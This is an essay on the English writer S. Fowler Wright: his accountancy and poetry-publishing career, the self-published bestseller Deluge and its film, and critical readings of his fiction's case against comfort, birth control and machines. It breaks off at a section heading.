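# S. Fowler Wright: his career, his fiction and his case against industrial civilisation

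## From accountancy and poetry publishing to a bestselling novel

Sydney Fowler Wright (1874–1965) was an English accountant who edited and published other people's poetry before he turned to novels. His first, *The Amphibians*, came out when he was fifty-one. He published his second, *Deluge*, himself. The novel, in which the sea covers most of England, made him famous in Britain and America for a few years. He went on to write about fifty more books, many of them detective stories. Readers now remember him mainly for his speculative fiction, much of it hostile to the comforts and machines of industrial society.

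Critics place that fiction in the scientific romance, the British tradition of speculative fiction that runs from H. G. Wells to about 1950, distinct from the science fiction of the American magazines. The critic Brian Stableford, who later edited *Deluge* for a university press, wrote a history of the tradition, *Scientific Romance in Britain 1890–1950* (1985), which covers Wright and eleven other authors. David Y. Hughes objected in a review that Stableford "labels rather than defines", building the genre out of imaginary voyages, utopias, evolutionary fantasies, future-war stories and visions of last things without ever giving a test for membership. In practice, membership depends mostly on country and period. Wright qualifies on both, although he also sold stories to the American magazine *Weird Tales*.

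### Smethwick, Birmingham and the accounts office

Wright was born on Holly Street in Smethwick, an industrial town on the edge of Birmingham. His father, Stephen, was an accountant and a Baptist lay preacher. Biographers disagree about his schooling. Faig and Haden (2022), in *Three Generations of the Family of Author Sydney Fowler Wright (1874-1965)*, place him at King Edward's School in the centre of Birmingham and credit him with a strong education. Richardson (2023), in *S. Fowler Wright*, names the same school but says he left early to educate himself. Another account says he left school at eleven and read literature through his adolescence whenever he was not working. These accounts could all be true if he spent only a short time at King Edward's. The census shows only that he was a schoolboy of seven in 1881 and an accountant's clerk of seventeen in 1891, still living in his father's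 house. Faig and Haden wonder whether he was clerking for his father.

Wright stayed in accountancy until middle age. By 1901 he was a public accountant, and he worked for the Clarence Property Company in Birmingham that year and again in 1906. In 1911 he was listed as a chartered accountant at Beoley, Worcestershire, with six children in the house. He had four more children by a second marriage, and Richardson attributes Wright's long career in accountancy to the cost of two families. The work evidently paid, since in the 1920s he was living at Oaklands, a large house in the suburb of Handsworth Wood, where one of his sons remembered poetry meetings.

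### The Empire Poetry League and Merton Press

Those meetings belonged to the Empire Poetry League, a society that Wright helped to found in 1917. It grew out of wartime patriotism and attracted some well-known members, including G. K. Chesterton, but it soon came to serve largely Wright's own purposes. He was an officer of the society, edited its journal, *Poetry* (later *Poetry and the Play*), until 1932, and ran its book imprint, Merton Press.

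Merton Press specialised in anthologies of living poets, usually one county or region to a volume. *Poets of Merseyside* came out in 1923, *Birmingham Poetry* and a Somerset volume in 1924, and Yorkshire and Warwickshire volumes in 1925. This was a sensible plan for a small press, since the poets and their neighbours would presumably be the first to buy each book. The League also reached beyond Britain, as the "Empire" in its name implied. Merton published *From Overseas*, an anthology of verse from the dominions and colonies, in about 1924, according to the Online Books Page's bibliography of his works, *More about S. Fowler Wright*. The National Library of Jamaica's *JE Clare Mcfarlane* records that the poet J. E. Clare McFarlane founded a Jamaican branch of the League in September 1923. McFarlane, who later became Jamaica's poet laureate, is also the source of the best-known claim about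 the sales of *Deluge*.

Few of the League's new poets became well known. The exception was Olaf Stapledon, who later wrote *Last and First Men*. Merton Press printed his early work, and Wright promoted him from 1923. Stapledon was an odd choice for an editor who campaigned against free verse, and some critics have suspected that Wright's support was more tactical than heartfelt.

Wright also published his own work in the journal, serialising his verse translations of Dante's *Inferno* and *Purgatorio*. He translated the *Paradiso* too. The work he cared about most was a very long poem on King Arthur. A small part of it, *Scenes from the Morte d'Arthur*, was his first book, published in 1919 under the name Alan Seymour, which is close to the name of one of his sons. Merton Press issued *The Ballad of Elaine* in 1926. According to Faig and Haden, the manuscript of the epic was destroyed in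 a bombing raid and Wright rewrote it in old age. He never saw it in print. The complete poem, *The Song of Arthur*, is now free to read on a website devoted to his works.

*The Amphibians*, a journey into a far future without human beings, was also a Merton book. Reference works date it to 1924 or 1925, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Wright, S Fowler* gives both years, 1924 in the text and 1925 in the list of editions. The list is the better guide because it covers each edition separately. It also includes a revised 1925 printing, with a new preface and a subtitle that moves the story from 500,000 years ahead to 50,000.

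### How *Deluge* reached its readers

By then Wright may already have written *Deluge*. HiLobrow's *Radium Age 100 (24)*, an entry in a list of early science-fiction novels, dates the writing to some years before publication. He wrote the book while practising as an accountant and could not sell it to a commercial publisher.

Merton Press then failed in 1926 or 1927. Its imprint is on *The Ballad of Elaine* (1926), but *Deluge* came out in 1927 from Fowler Wright Books, a company Wright had set up after the collapse. He was now his own publisher, and the new company, unlike Merton Press, bore his name. It also took over some of the League's work, including the East Anglian county anthology of 1928.

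Self-publishing a novel was unusual at the time, and the first printing of *Deluge* was small, but good reviews made up for that. Edward Shanks praised the book in the *London Mercury*, and the novelists Storm Jameson and Clemence Dane recommended it in magazines. The reviews attracted the Cosmopolitan Book Corporation in New York, which published an American edition in 1928; *Time* reviewed it that March. Many reference works date the novel to 1928 because they follow this first commercial edition, but the London edition appeared in 1927, as the Austrian Academy of Sciences' library catalogue confirms in its record of the modern reissue.

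There is good evidence that the American edition sold very well, but the figure in circulation, 100,000 copies, rests only on the word of McFarlane, the founder of the Jamaican branch and an ally of Wright's, who was writing from Jamaica. Faig and Haden quote McFarlane as saying that Wright's book reached that total through book clubs and so "earned him the active animosity of established publishers", who sold through bookshops. They cite no publisher's accounts to support this. A bookseller's description on Biblio's *DELUGE, a romance* page gives the book-club claim a little independent support, as it mentions a copy whose owner noted in 1928 that the title was a Book of the Month Club selection. Richardson calls the novel an American best-seller without giving a number, and a review of the reissue in the KRAB Archive's *Deluge* describes it as "selling handsomely" in the United States.

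McFarlane also charged that the offended publishers helped to bring down the Empire Poetry League. The League did collapse in 1932, but any grudge that established publishers held against Wright did not stop them from publishing him. Victor Gollancz published his next novel, *The Island of Captain Sparrow*, in 1928, and Collins published *The World Below*, which joined *The Amphibians* to a second part, in 1929. Harrap, Jarrolds and Robert Hale also published him in the 1930s. There was therefore no boycott of Wright himself, which makes a campaign against the League seem less likely.

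### The film

In 1933, five years after the American edition, Wright was offering Hollywood studios a script of his own, and in May he accepted $5,000 for an option. HiLobrow places the sale of the film rights before the book's American success, which cannot be right given these dates. The producers discarded Wright's script and worked fast. TCM's *Deluge* page lists a seventy-minute film made by K.B.S. Productions, distributed by RKO and released on 18 August 1933.

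The film moves the disaster from the English Midlands to the United States, and its centrepiece is the destruction of New York by earthquake and tidal wave. It keeps the central triangle of a man, the wife he believes dead and the swimmer he meets after the flood, but changes the ending. According to Moria Reviews' *Deluge*, it also drops much of Wright's social lecturing. Wright watched the last scenes being shot. He called the film "ghastly" in his diary and advised his children not to see it.

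Faig and Haden understand that the distributor went bankrupt soon after the film's release, that the film disappeared from cinemas, and that this ended Wright's hopes of a career as a screenwriter, though others consider it a modest hit for RKO. Republic Pictures bought the film for its footage of the drowning city and reused the shots in its own productions until 1949. The complete film was missing for decades, until an Italian-dubbed print surfaced in 1981 and a negative with the English soundtrack in 2016. Only one other work by Wright was adapted for the screen, the murder mystery *Three Witnesses*, in 1935.

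### Living by the pen

The success of *Deluge* let Wright give up accountancy for full-time writing in his mid-fifties. In 1929 he published the sequel, *Dawn*, and, through his own company, the non-fiction book *Police and Public*. He followed these with *Elfwin*, a historical novel about Anglo-Saxon Mercia, in 1930 and a two-part life of Sir Walter Scott in 1932. He wrote for the *Evening Standard* and the *Daily Mirror* and spoke on the radio. A trip to Germany in 1934 for the *Sunday Dispatch* led to three novels about a coming war.

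Crime fiction became his staple. He published *The King Against Anne Bickerton* (1930) as Sydney Fowler and kept that name for his detective stories in Britain, though some appeared in America under his full name. *The Bell Street Murders*, for instance, came out in 1931 under Sydney Fowler in London and S. Fowler Wright in New York. Faig and Haden connect the run of mysteries with the Depression and his young family; his youngest child was born in 1932, when he was fifty-eight. He worked quickly, publishing three crime novels and a future-war novel in 1936 alone.

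His more ambitious projects fared worse. His Arthurian epic and *For God and Spain*, a long historical novel about Cortez, were both still unpublished when he died, and he never wrote the third part he had planned for *The Amphibians*. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls his whole career "a chronicle of frustrations". That seems too harsh for a man who supported a family on his books through the 1930s, but it fits the two works he valued most.

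### Bookshop, reprints and last years

During the Second World War Wright ran a literary and distribution agency in Fetter Lane, London. Bombs soon drove him out, and he opened a large shop selling new books opposite the British Museum. The shop moved to Kensington High Street in 1951 and closed in 1954. These details come from an article by his son. Faig and Haden, who summarise it, blame the closure on post-war government restrictions and the arrival of television.

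In the late 1940s Wright also edited a trade journal, *Books of Today*, and used its name as an imprint, printed on title pages as "Books for Today", to reissue his early fiction. Its 1946 publications included *The Witchfinder*, a collection of stories, and a pamphlet that reprinted two stories from his 1932 collection *The New Gods Lead*. Wright, then seventy-two, was publishing his own fiction again, as he had at fifty-three, but with much less effect. Some copies reached readers abroad, and the American science-fiction writer Robert Silverberg recalled getting a signed copy of *The World Below* direct from England.

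American publishers did more to keep Wright's work in print. Arkham House, a small press devoted to weird fiction, issued an enlarged edition of his short stories in 1949 as *The Throne of Saturn*. In 1951 a New York paperback line reprinted *The World Below* as two separate volumes. That spring the American fan and collector Forrest J Ackerman, in London for a science-fiction convention, announced Wright as one of the notable guests. Fancyclopedia's *S. Fowler Wright*, an entry in an encyclopedia of science-fiction fandom, notes that none of the convention reports mentions him, so he probably did not attend.

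His last novel to appear as science fiction in his lifetime was *Spiders' War*, published in New York in 1954. Two very short pieces followed, in 1955 and 1963. He kept writing, but almost none of the later work found a publisher, and the manuscripts are reported lost. One exception, the fantasy *Inquisitive Angel*, was published in 2010. Wright died at Midhurst in Sussex on 25 February 1965, aged ninety-one. According to Richardson, the British press took little notice of his death.

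## The Amphibians and Deluge as arguments about civilisation

In his first two novels Wright got rid of industrial England. *The Amphibians* is set so far in the future that nobody remembers it, and in *Deluge* the sea covers it. This let him look at law and government from outside, and in both books he asked what gives anyone the right to make rules for other people.

### A journey 500,000 years ahead

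*The Amphibians* became the first half of Wright's *The World Below* (1929). Its unnamed narrator urgently needs money, so he travels to the future when a Professor Danby offers him a large cheque to look for two men who have vanished. Danby has built a round, metal-walled room that sends its contents 500,000 years forward. A traveller can spend a year there and return two minutes after leaving. The narrator packs sandwiches and takes an axe, because he fells trees in his spare time.

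He arrives in the dark, in a world where a day lasts more than four times as long as ours. At dawn he sees a polished, opal-coloured road between a cliff and a plain of giant plants shaped like cabbages. One of the plants seizes a furred, web-handed runner in its tentacles, and he cuts her free. She is dying, and she asks him telepathically to carry a message to her people.

Her people, the Amphibians, have no sexes, do not age and can go for months without food. They communicate by thought, so they have no use for names. Seven Leaders govern them by thinking about a question until all seven agree, and the rest accept the decision. They regard the narrator as a poor kind of animal, with "a body of deplorable weakness" and indecent clothes.

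The Dwellers, a race of giants, own the land and live beneath it. Long ago they let the Amphibians keep the rocky islets offshore as long as they kept the Dwellers' tanks full of fish, had no dealings with the other continents and never went inland. One of the seven Leaders was away when the others made this treaty, so she feels no duty to keep it, and her secret trips inland set off the plot. A second Leader goes to look for her and falls into a trap set by the Killers, small, savage creatures that boil their prey alive. The narrator joins the rescue.

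The Dwellers know of countless earlier civilisations, all of which destroyed themselves through "the misuse of their own discoveries", and they put all their effort into avoiding the same end. They have conquered disease and ageing, but after many centuries their minds tire and they begin to want to die. They have also almost stopped having daughters. Fewer than seventy women of marriageable age remain, and only three of some forty children are girls. Wright gives no settled cause for this, and the Dwellers' own experts disagree about it. His pessimism is plain, since the one society that set out to avoid self-destruction is dying out anyway.

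### What Wright took from Wells, Dante and Homer

Wright was open about his debt to H. G. Wells. The narrator mentions having read *The Time Machine*, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction notes that Wright acknowledged the influence in the preface to his second edition. In Wells's 1895 novel, an inventor travels to the year 802,701 and finds two peoples, the childlike Eloi above ground and the Morlocks, who live below and eat them. Wright kept the journey and the division between surface and underground. He may also have borrowed the fire that Wells's traveller lights to hold off the Morlocks, which burns down a forest. Wright's narrator uses fire against the Killers, but as it catches, his companion tells him that fire is the one thing the Dwellers will not endure. He tries to stamp it out, but it spreads and burns down the whole settlement.

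Wright departs from Wells mainly in his choice of future peoples. The Eloi and Morlocks descend from the idle rich and the workers of Wells's own day, so *The Time Machine* is a warning about the English class system. In Wright's future, mankind is extinct and its successors are not descended from it. Wells's traveller is cleverer than anyone he meets and works out the history of the place for himself, whereas Wright's narrator is usually the most ignorant creature present. The people underground are his superiors, and his companion on the surface has to hold his hand to keep him on his feet.

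The Encyclopedia also traces the book's imagery to Dante's *Inferno*, which Wright translated, and its structure to the *Odyssey*. The narrator goes down an endless spiral passage, and later a wiser companion guides him through the dark, as Virgil guides Dante. Wright drops a bench of judges into a boiling tank, much as Dante puts officials who sold justice in boiling pitch. The string of monsters and perils comes from the *Odyssey*, and at least one episode looks like a direct borrowing. A giant carries the narrator to an underground recess, eats a live captive in front of him and falls asleep, and the narrator escapes, as Odysseus escapes the Cyclops. But Wright's giant is sad and mutters to himself as he eats, and the narrator, remembering that humane people swallow live oysters, cannot quite call him savage.

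Without its third part, the book has no proper ending, as Standard Ebooks' *The World Below* notes. This does not weaken the case against the narrator's own world, because most of it comes in conversations throughout the story.

### The Amphibian's verdict on mankind

One of these conversations begins when the narrator, hungry after swimming across a lake, nibbles a fruit he has picked from a tree. His Amphibian companion asks whether he really cannot tell if it will kill him. He explains that humans rely on tradition to know what is safe, and she asks how, in that case, they come to know so much about poison.

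His answer becomes a confession about how his own people use poison. Doctors, he says, give it to the sick in small doses, and people secretly give it to relatives whose deaths would profit them. The law breaks the neck of a poisoner who succeeds, after keeping him in mental agony for weeks, but treats one who fails more gently. Courts require less proof for more repellent crimes. Trials also publish the name of the poison, the dose and how to obtain it, which gives future murderers the information they need. People poison the food of wild animals that annoy them, and the animals they keep for work or meat have partly lost the instinct to avoid poison.

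She concludes that human beings, taken together, show "a stupidity which it must be hard to rival" in any age. She is glad to hear that people have not yet reached some parts of the earth, because those parts must still be clean. Besides cruelty, she charges human beings with calling themselves supreme because they can kill everything else, and with making laws that spread the harm they exist to prevent.

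Wright weighted this trial by making its only witness a man with a grudge against his own society. On the march to the Killers' stronghold, the narrator has already told her that his people have "no individual freedom" and pay men to make laws that nobody could learn in full. But Wright also let him make a fair point, when he asks how the Amphibians can despise killing if they herd fish into the Dwellers' tanks to be eaten. She replies that her Leaders arranged it long ago and that she has never thought to question it, which a human could also say about most of the customs she condemns.

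### The trial of the judges

In her verdict on mankind, the Amphibian also agrees with her Leader that the narrator belongs with the Bat-wings, winged creatures from another country whom she and the narrator have met in the Killers' pens. Seven of them are judges, and the other two are householders whose complaint alerted the Dwellers to the judges' conduct. The Dwellers have condemned all nine to death. The narrator and the Amphibian stop to rehear the case while the buildings burn around them.

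The judges had sentenced a servant for theft because she ate some of her employers' store of food. Industrial work had ruined her wings, and she was going blind and starving. Her employers had refused her food, advised her on methods of suicide and recommended a doctor who would kill her free of charge. The court gave her eight strokes of the scourge, and sixteen more when she tried to escape before her appeal.

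The Amphibian prosecutes, and she keeps asking whether the servant had consented to these laws. The chief judge says that a civilised state has to assume consent or it could not continue. She answers, "It is not self-evident that every civilised community should continue." He says that judges only administer the law and that the whole nation is responsible for it. She replies that a nation could be responsible only for a law everyone had agreed to, and that otherwise the blame lies with those who make or support it, and most of all with those who enforce it.

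The narrator, whom the prisoners have chosen to decide their fate, goes further and says that a judge who knowingly enforces an unjust law is worse than one who takes money from a litigant, because the first is "bribed by the State to do injustice" and runs no risk. He then pulls out the floor bars and drops the prisoners into the boiling water.

This ending damages the argument. The chief judge has pointed out that he too is condemned under a code he had never heard of, let alone accepted. The narrator can only reply that the Dwellers were not trying to govern the Bat-wings but thought that such minds should not exist. If that is a good enough reason to kill them, consent hardly matters. Wright probably saw the difficulty. The Amphibian, who at first wanted the judges dead, is by then no longer certain and has stopped pressing for their deaths, and the narrator later feels some unease about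 his verdict.

### The flood and the survivors

In *Deluge* Wright moved the question of consent to England. The land sinks, and the Midlands survive only as a group of islands. According to *Time*, most people have fled in the wrong direction, north. The survivors are a few miners, labourers and vagabonds, with too few women among them.

Martin Webster, a lawyer, loses his wife Helen and their two children in the storm and believes them dead. Claire Arlington, a powerful swimmer, is stranded with two men who mean to rape her. According to the KRAB Archive's review, she escapes by swimming from island to island until she comes ashore where Martin is sitting. A gang has seen her too. She and Martin join forces and become lovers, and then Helen turns out to be alive. The 1928 American edition of *Deluge* names its sections after the three characters: "Martin and Helen", "Claire", and "Martin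 and Claire".

Wright told more of the story in *Dawn* (1929). Readers usually treat it as a sequel, but *A Twin Review*, a fan's notice of both novels, describes *Dawn* as the main account of the flood and *Deluge* as an expansion of one part of it.

### What law and leadership rest on

Two old ideas in political philosophy help in reading these novels. The state of nature is human life imagined without government or settled law. Thomas Hobbes, writing in 1651, thought it would be a war of everyone against everyone. Jean-Jacques Rousseau, a century later, imagined early humans as solitary and mostly harmless, and blamed property and society for making them vicious. The social contract is the idea that authority rests on an agreement among the people who live under it. Hobbes thought people make that agreement out of fear, to escape the violence.

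Helen's return causes the survivors' hardest dispute, because it leaves Martin, now their leader, with two wives in a community where many men have none. According to *A Twin Review*, the resulting rule requires everyone except the Websters to be monogamous and forbids the men without partners from sharing any women in common. English law would not have produced this rule, but the survivors need one because men will otherwise fight over women or seize them, as the gangs do. The rule has authority because people who could break it choose to live by it.

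The exception for Martin is harder to defend. If the rule exists because there are too few women, his exemption makes the shortage worse. Wright's answer seems to be that the group needs Martin's leadership more than it needs equality, and must accept his privilege to keep it. On this view, Martin leads because he is useful and trusted, not because of his birth or any office he held before the flood. The Amphibian's question to the judge still applies: did the men without wives consent, or did Martin assume that they had? *A Twin Review* remarks that the arrangement works better in the book than it would in life. The objection is fair, because Wright made his social contract look stable partly by writing followers who keep to it.

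### Does Wright glorify nature?

The Encyclopedia finds a "Rousseau-esque glorification of Nature" in *Dawn*, along with bitter comment on comfort and civilisation. This is partly right, because Wright plainly thought that some people would live better after the flood than before it. His best example is Claire, whose strength and nerve save her.

But the violence among the survivors is much closer to Hobbes. Glenn (2017), in *Best 1927 Adventures (1)*, describes Martin and Claire stocking up on food, fighting off feral dogs and battling "sex-starved and flood-maddened" men. He also quotes the *Time* review's remark that "a relic of civilized scruple" keeps Martin from killing at one point. If the reviewer's phrase is accurate, Martin's restraint in that scene comes from his old life, not from nature.

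A defender of the Rousseau reading could reply that these men are products of industrial England, and that they run wild because they had always relied on the police to restrain them. That would explain the gangs but not the animals in *The Amphibians*, which are violent even though no society has corrupted them. In one scene a comical, round-bodied grazing beast swallows a sleeping cub, apparently as a joke. The cub's mother, a creature like a small panther whose courage Wright admired, bites through the beast's trunk foot by foot, tears it open and lifts the cub out alive.

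The Encyclopedia also suggests that the *Deluge* books might have counted as libertarian science fiction if a later author had written them, meaning stories in which people do best with as little government as possible. The trial of the Bat-wings supports a libertarian reading even more strongly than *Deluge* does. The Amphibian tells the judges that the rights of a community "must always be subordinate to those of the individuals who compose it", which is close to a libertarian creed. The Encyclopedia qualifies the label because Wright is "far more realistic about the dangerousness of human beings on the loose". If his survivors were simply left alone, the strongest gang would rule them.

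Wright's trust in leaders is a further reason for caution. The same Amphibian who defends the individual against the state also says, "Our Leaders are always right." She argues with one of them and gets the plan changed, but she would not have acted without permission. Martin's community likewise lets its leader decide matters as private as marriage, and exempts him from what he decides. Wright hated laws made by strangers and enforced by officials, but he objected much less to obedience when followers knew their ruler.

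## Wright's case against comfort, birth control and machines

Wright respected leaders whom their followers knew, but he despised the "new gods" that he thought most people in modern England obeyed. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction identifies the gods in the title of his 1932 story collection, *The New Gods Lead*, as Comfort and Cowardice. Seven of the stories, grouped under the heading "Where the New Gods Lead", describe futures that Wright dreaded. He had sold three of the seven to American magazines in 1929.

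Together the stories make one argument. People accept each new comfort because it spares them some labour, pain or danger. But whoever runs the machine or service that provides it gains power over the people who use it. Those people also get less practice at facing danger, so they find the remaining dangers harder to bear and ask for more protection. They have fewer children, because a child is expensive, tiring and a likely source of grief. In the end they are safe, but they have given up their freedom and most of their descendants, and they have no purpose beyond their own ease. Once ease bores them, they have no reason to continue. All this can happen even if everyone means well throughout.

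In his introduction to Faig and Haden's family history, David Haden describes Wright's politics as "pro civil-liberties, pro procreation and anti big-business". Wright's argument connects these positions, since officials and large companies both grow by sparing people trouble, and he seems to have thought that parents had the most reason to resist them. In "Automata", the best known of the 1929 stories, the rebels are the people who still have children.

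### "Automata"

*Weird Tales* published "Automata" in September 1929. The story has three short episodes, each set later than the one before, and Glenn (2010) summarises them in *Radium-Age Robots*. In the first, set in Wright's own day or soon after, a distinguished scientist named Dr. Tilwin addresses the British Association for the Advancement of Science, whose annual meetings presented new research to the public. He announces that machines are already superior to human beings in some ways and will soon take over human prerogatives.

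The second episode is set some time after the twentieth century, when intelligent machines are everywhere and people have almost stopped having children. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, a chapter on early ideas about self-reproducing machines, points out that Wright's machines eventually reproduce without human help and even design their own offspring. The chapter suggests that the story may have been the first in the American pulp magazines to use the idea.

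In the last episode a man is drawing a picture, one of the few jobs still open to human beings because it takes imagination, which the machines lack. He fails to finish the drawing properly and receives a death sentence. Glenn calls him one of the last people on Earth, but in Wright's text he is the last man living, though he does not know it, so the human race ends because of an unsatisfactory drawing. His usefulness had kept him alive, and he is condemned for losing it, not because anyone hates or fears him.

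Wright explains how this came about in a long passage of the third episode, which Glenn (2022) reprints in *Radium Age AI*. The passage describes a war between people rather than a revolt of the machines, since the only rebels it mentions are human. Some populations, particularly in the old cities, had persisted in having "useless unsanitary children". Machines that did not cry out when hurt or sleep on duty crushed them. These were early machines, "directed and controlled by the men that made them", and "the men who fought beside them had shared their triumph".

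Competition explains only the loss of jobs. The steam plough and the car replaced the horse, industrial workers disappeared under "the pressure of economic law", and helmsmen, pilots and chauffeurs followed. Wright uses worship of the machine to explain why people stopped having children and why they let the process continue once it had begun to kill them. They had come to regard the machine as a god before they realised that they had a new religion, and they accepted the deaths it caused "without protest or regret". Servants disappeared because fashion required it. Even the wars, which might have wrecked the machinery, only subdued peoples "who had not learnt the new worship". Machines therefore replaced people because people surrendered to them, though competition made surrender attractive and armed men imposed it on those who refused.

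*Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* instead reads the story as one in which machines are the inevitable next stage of evolution. The passage partly supports this reading, since it describes the doom of mankind as "logically foreshadowed" and places the machines in "a higher natural order". If that is Wright's own opinion, nobody is to blame and his satire has no target. But much of the passage follows the thoughts of the last man, who has spent his life under the machines, and the phrase about unsanitary children is clearly their language, not Wright's. The talk of a higher order is probably theirs too. The text also names one thing that could have saved mankind, "a war sufficiently disastrous to destroy the world's machinery". If such a war would have worked, the outcome was not inevitable.

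Much of this comes from Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), which includes a treatise arguing that machines are evolving faster than people. The treatise presents a choice between "much present suffering" and gradual replacement by "our own creatures". It criticises the many people who are content to be replaced because they expect the machines to keep them as people keep horses and dogs, perhaps in greater comfort. Wright answers them in his sentence about the car. Once people had engines, they did not keep the horse in comfort, and it "died out to make place for these mechanisms".

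Wright's ending was unusual compared with those of two other well-known stories of the period. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live underground and depend on a vast Machine, and they die when it breaks down. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), artificial workers rise against their makers and exterminate them. Better maintenance might have prevented the first disaster, and more obedient robots the second, but neither would prevent Wright's ending because his machines don't break down or rebel.

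### Cars, breeding and long life

Three other stories in *The New Gods Lead* address different parts of Wright's case. The Encyclopedia describes "Justice" as a polemic against the motor car and "P.N. 40" as one against birth control, and calls "The Rat" a fantasy of immortality.

Wright makes his complaint about cars most clearly in "Automata". London was introducing one-way traffic schemes in the 1920s, and in the last episode he describes one such trial, from the far future, as an early sacrifice to the machine. The planners thought the new system might improve the traffic's "speed and comfort". They went ahead although they expected it to kill an extra hundred Londoners, whose deaths "had been foreseen and fore-calculated". Wright objected that officials had knowingly accepted the deaths of people on foot for the convenience of drivers. He did not object to accidents as such, since his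 heroes run far greater risks than pedestrians do.

"P.N. 40" first appeared in *Red Book Magazine* in June 1929 as "Love in the Year 93 E.E.", a title that dates the story by a new official calendar. Its subject was plausible at the time, when many educated people supported eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children. In *A Modern Utopia* (1905) Wells had imagined a state that set conditions of age, health and income for parenthood. Wright treated this kind of state control and private birth control as two forms of one evil, although state control takes away a couple's choice about having children and contraception gives them one.

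Wright's attack on immortality fits his argument because death is the danger that people most want removed, and because a population that never dies has neither room nor need for children. He had already given the Dwellers in *The Amphibians* very long lives and very few daughters. He returned to the subject nine years after "The Rat", when he described what a society might do to its children to live longer.

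### *The Adventure of Wyndham Smith*

That description comes at the start of *The Adventure of Wyndham Smith* (1938), the fullest version of his case. Smith, a medical student at Guy's Hospital in London in 1937, finds himself in a room like black glass in the forty-fifth century. A courteous stranger tells him that people of the future have fetched many of his contemporaries, which is why so many missing persons are never traced. Nobody has travelled the other way, to the twentieth century, and the stranger tells Smith, "Having known it, you can't be surprised."

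The stranger then proudly recounts the history of surgery. Once surgeons could transplant every major organ, people began to trade them, and the courts filled with disputes. A man might complain that a swindler had talked him into exchanging a sound stomach for a heart with a bad valve. According to the stranger, the poor benefited because every child now had a value, "if not in itself, yet to prolong the existence of others". A poor man's heart might one day beat in a statesman. The state allowed some women to marry, and if they regularly produced children of good quality it repaired their bodies, so that a few lived for more than two hundred years. Even this system has since given way to more "orderly methods". Wright never linked comfort and childlessness more savagely than in this story, where children supply spare parts for old people who want to go on living.

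The plot depends on surgeons being able to exchange the self, or ego, between bodies, a technique that grew out of a trial. A rich criminal had given so many of his organs to his associates, including parts of his brain, that a court acquitted what remained of him. The government then paid for research into where a person is located, and the researchers found the ego in an unimaginably small cell at the back of the brain. A transferred ego loses its old memories and acquires those of its new brain, but keeps its own inclinations. When Smith's ego moves into a man called Colpeck-4XP, he remembers Colpeck's life and nothing of 1937. He is lying on a bed at midday, busy with his own thoughts, which is "the only occupation that most men had".

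Wright set this up like a controlled experiment. He gave one citizen of the future a twentieth-century will and left the man's body, education and memories alone. This citizen knows exactly what his neighbours know, so if he wants to live when they want to die, the difference must lie in his character. Wright chose the result, but the device clarifies his claim that comfort damaged the will and that more knowledge would not repair it.

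The neighbours' society is stagnant and sterile, and they decide on mass suicide and send mechanical Killers after the few who refuse. If the machines had simply attacked a contented people, a reader could have blamed the deaths on bad engineering. Because the people choose death in the safest society in history, Wright can present their end as the natural result of how they lived.

If the majority had only decided to die, the book would have been too easy on them. People who are tired of life and end it do no wrong to anyone else, and those who disagreed could have stayed behind and started again. By sending the Killers, the majority claims the right to end other people's lives as well as its own, which turns private despair into tyranny. The Amphibian's question about consent returns here, with everyone's life at stake. Sending machines is also cowardly, because it spares the majority from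 doing the killing. The hunt gives the refusers the danger that their society had abolished, so they now have to be brave and have something to live for.

The idea predated the novel, which Wright based partly on "Original Sin", a short story he had been unable to publish. The story appeared in *The Witchfinder* in 1946.

### The Wellsian reply

Wells, whom Wright hoped to rival as a social commentator, had written about the same subjects and reached nearly opposite conclusions. In *The World Set Free* scientists release atomic energy, nations use it to destroy one another's cities, and the survivors set up a world government that uses it to end poverty. In Wright's "Automata" a catastrophic war is also mankind's one hope, but only because it would destroy the machinery. Wells thought science had done harm because quarrelling states controlled it, and that a well-organised world could use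 it to free people from hunger, disease and drudgery. He counted birth control among its benefits and wrote the introduction to a book by the American campaigner Margaret Sanger.

The physicist J. D. Bernal went further in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*, published in the same year as "Automata". *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* describes his plan for hollow globes in space, each housing twenty or thirty thousand people and able to build others like itself. He expected people to replace more and more of their bodies with artificial parts, and called normal man "an evolutionary dead end". Bernal knew that many people felt a "quite real distaste and hatred" for mechanisation, but he treated this feeling as an obstacle to overcome, while Wright considered it a healthy instinct. But Bernal also thought it possible that people would choose a simpler life closer to nature, or that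 mankind would divide into two races, one following each path.

Wright agreed with Wells and Bernal that machines would transform human life and could remove most of its hardships, but they disagreed about whether people need hardship to have reasons to live. Wells and Bernal thought that people who no longer had to struggle for food and safety would find better things to do, such as research, art and exploration. Wright thought that courage, love and the wish for children grow out of danger and need, and would soon disappear without them.

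Fiction cannot settle whether Wright or Wells was nearer the truth about comfort. In a later preface to *The World Set Free*, Wells (1914) called it one of his "fantasias of possibility", stories about how some force of the present day might develop. Such a story can show that a sequence of events is coherent, but not how likely it is. It can also make readers notice a harm they had stopped seeing, as Wright did with the hundred Londoners. But Wright's idle citizens despair and the citizens of Wells's utopias flourish because their authors wrote them that way. The evidence has to come from what people did as their lives became more comfortable.

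### Moskowitz's objection and Haden's defence

Sam Moskowitz, an American historian of science fiction, surveyed Wright's imaginative work in 1965 and compared him with the individualist novelist Ayn Rand. He apparently disapproved of Wright's alarm about easy birth control and mass car ownership. Haden reports this objection secondhand, having been unable to obtain the essay. He concedes that Wright "became something of a bore" on these subjects, but judges him "both prescient and correct". He thinks that contraception and the car transformed traditional society, as Wright expected, and that their triumph by the 1960s does not prove Wright wrong.

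These are separate claims, and the first is easier to defend. Wright looked like a poor prophet when Moskowitz was writing, because British births had risen after the war and peaked in 1964. Since the early 1970s, however, British women have had too few children on average to replace the population, and the same is now true of most rich countries. Wright saw that comfortable people might choose small families, but nothing so far suggests that they lose the will to live, as his characters do.

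Wright's case against cars has held up less well. Motor traffic killed about 7,300 people in Great Britain in 1934. It now kills fewer than a quarter as many a year, although there are more than ten times as many vehicles. Driving tests, speed limits, seat belts and better roads brought the number down. Wells believed in this kind of organised improvement, but Wright did not. Wright's moral point still partly holds, because governments accept a predictable number of deaths in exchange for fast travel.

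Wright's own principles raise a difficulty for Haden's second claim, that Wright was correct. Wright held that a community's rights come second to those of its members. That is a good reason to oppose a state that decides who may breed, but most couples who use birth control are deciding for themselves. Wright could call their choice cowardly, but wanting a law against it would have been inconsistent with his principles.

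## How critics rank him, and the dispute over his 1930s novels

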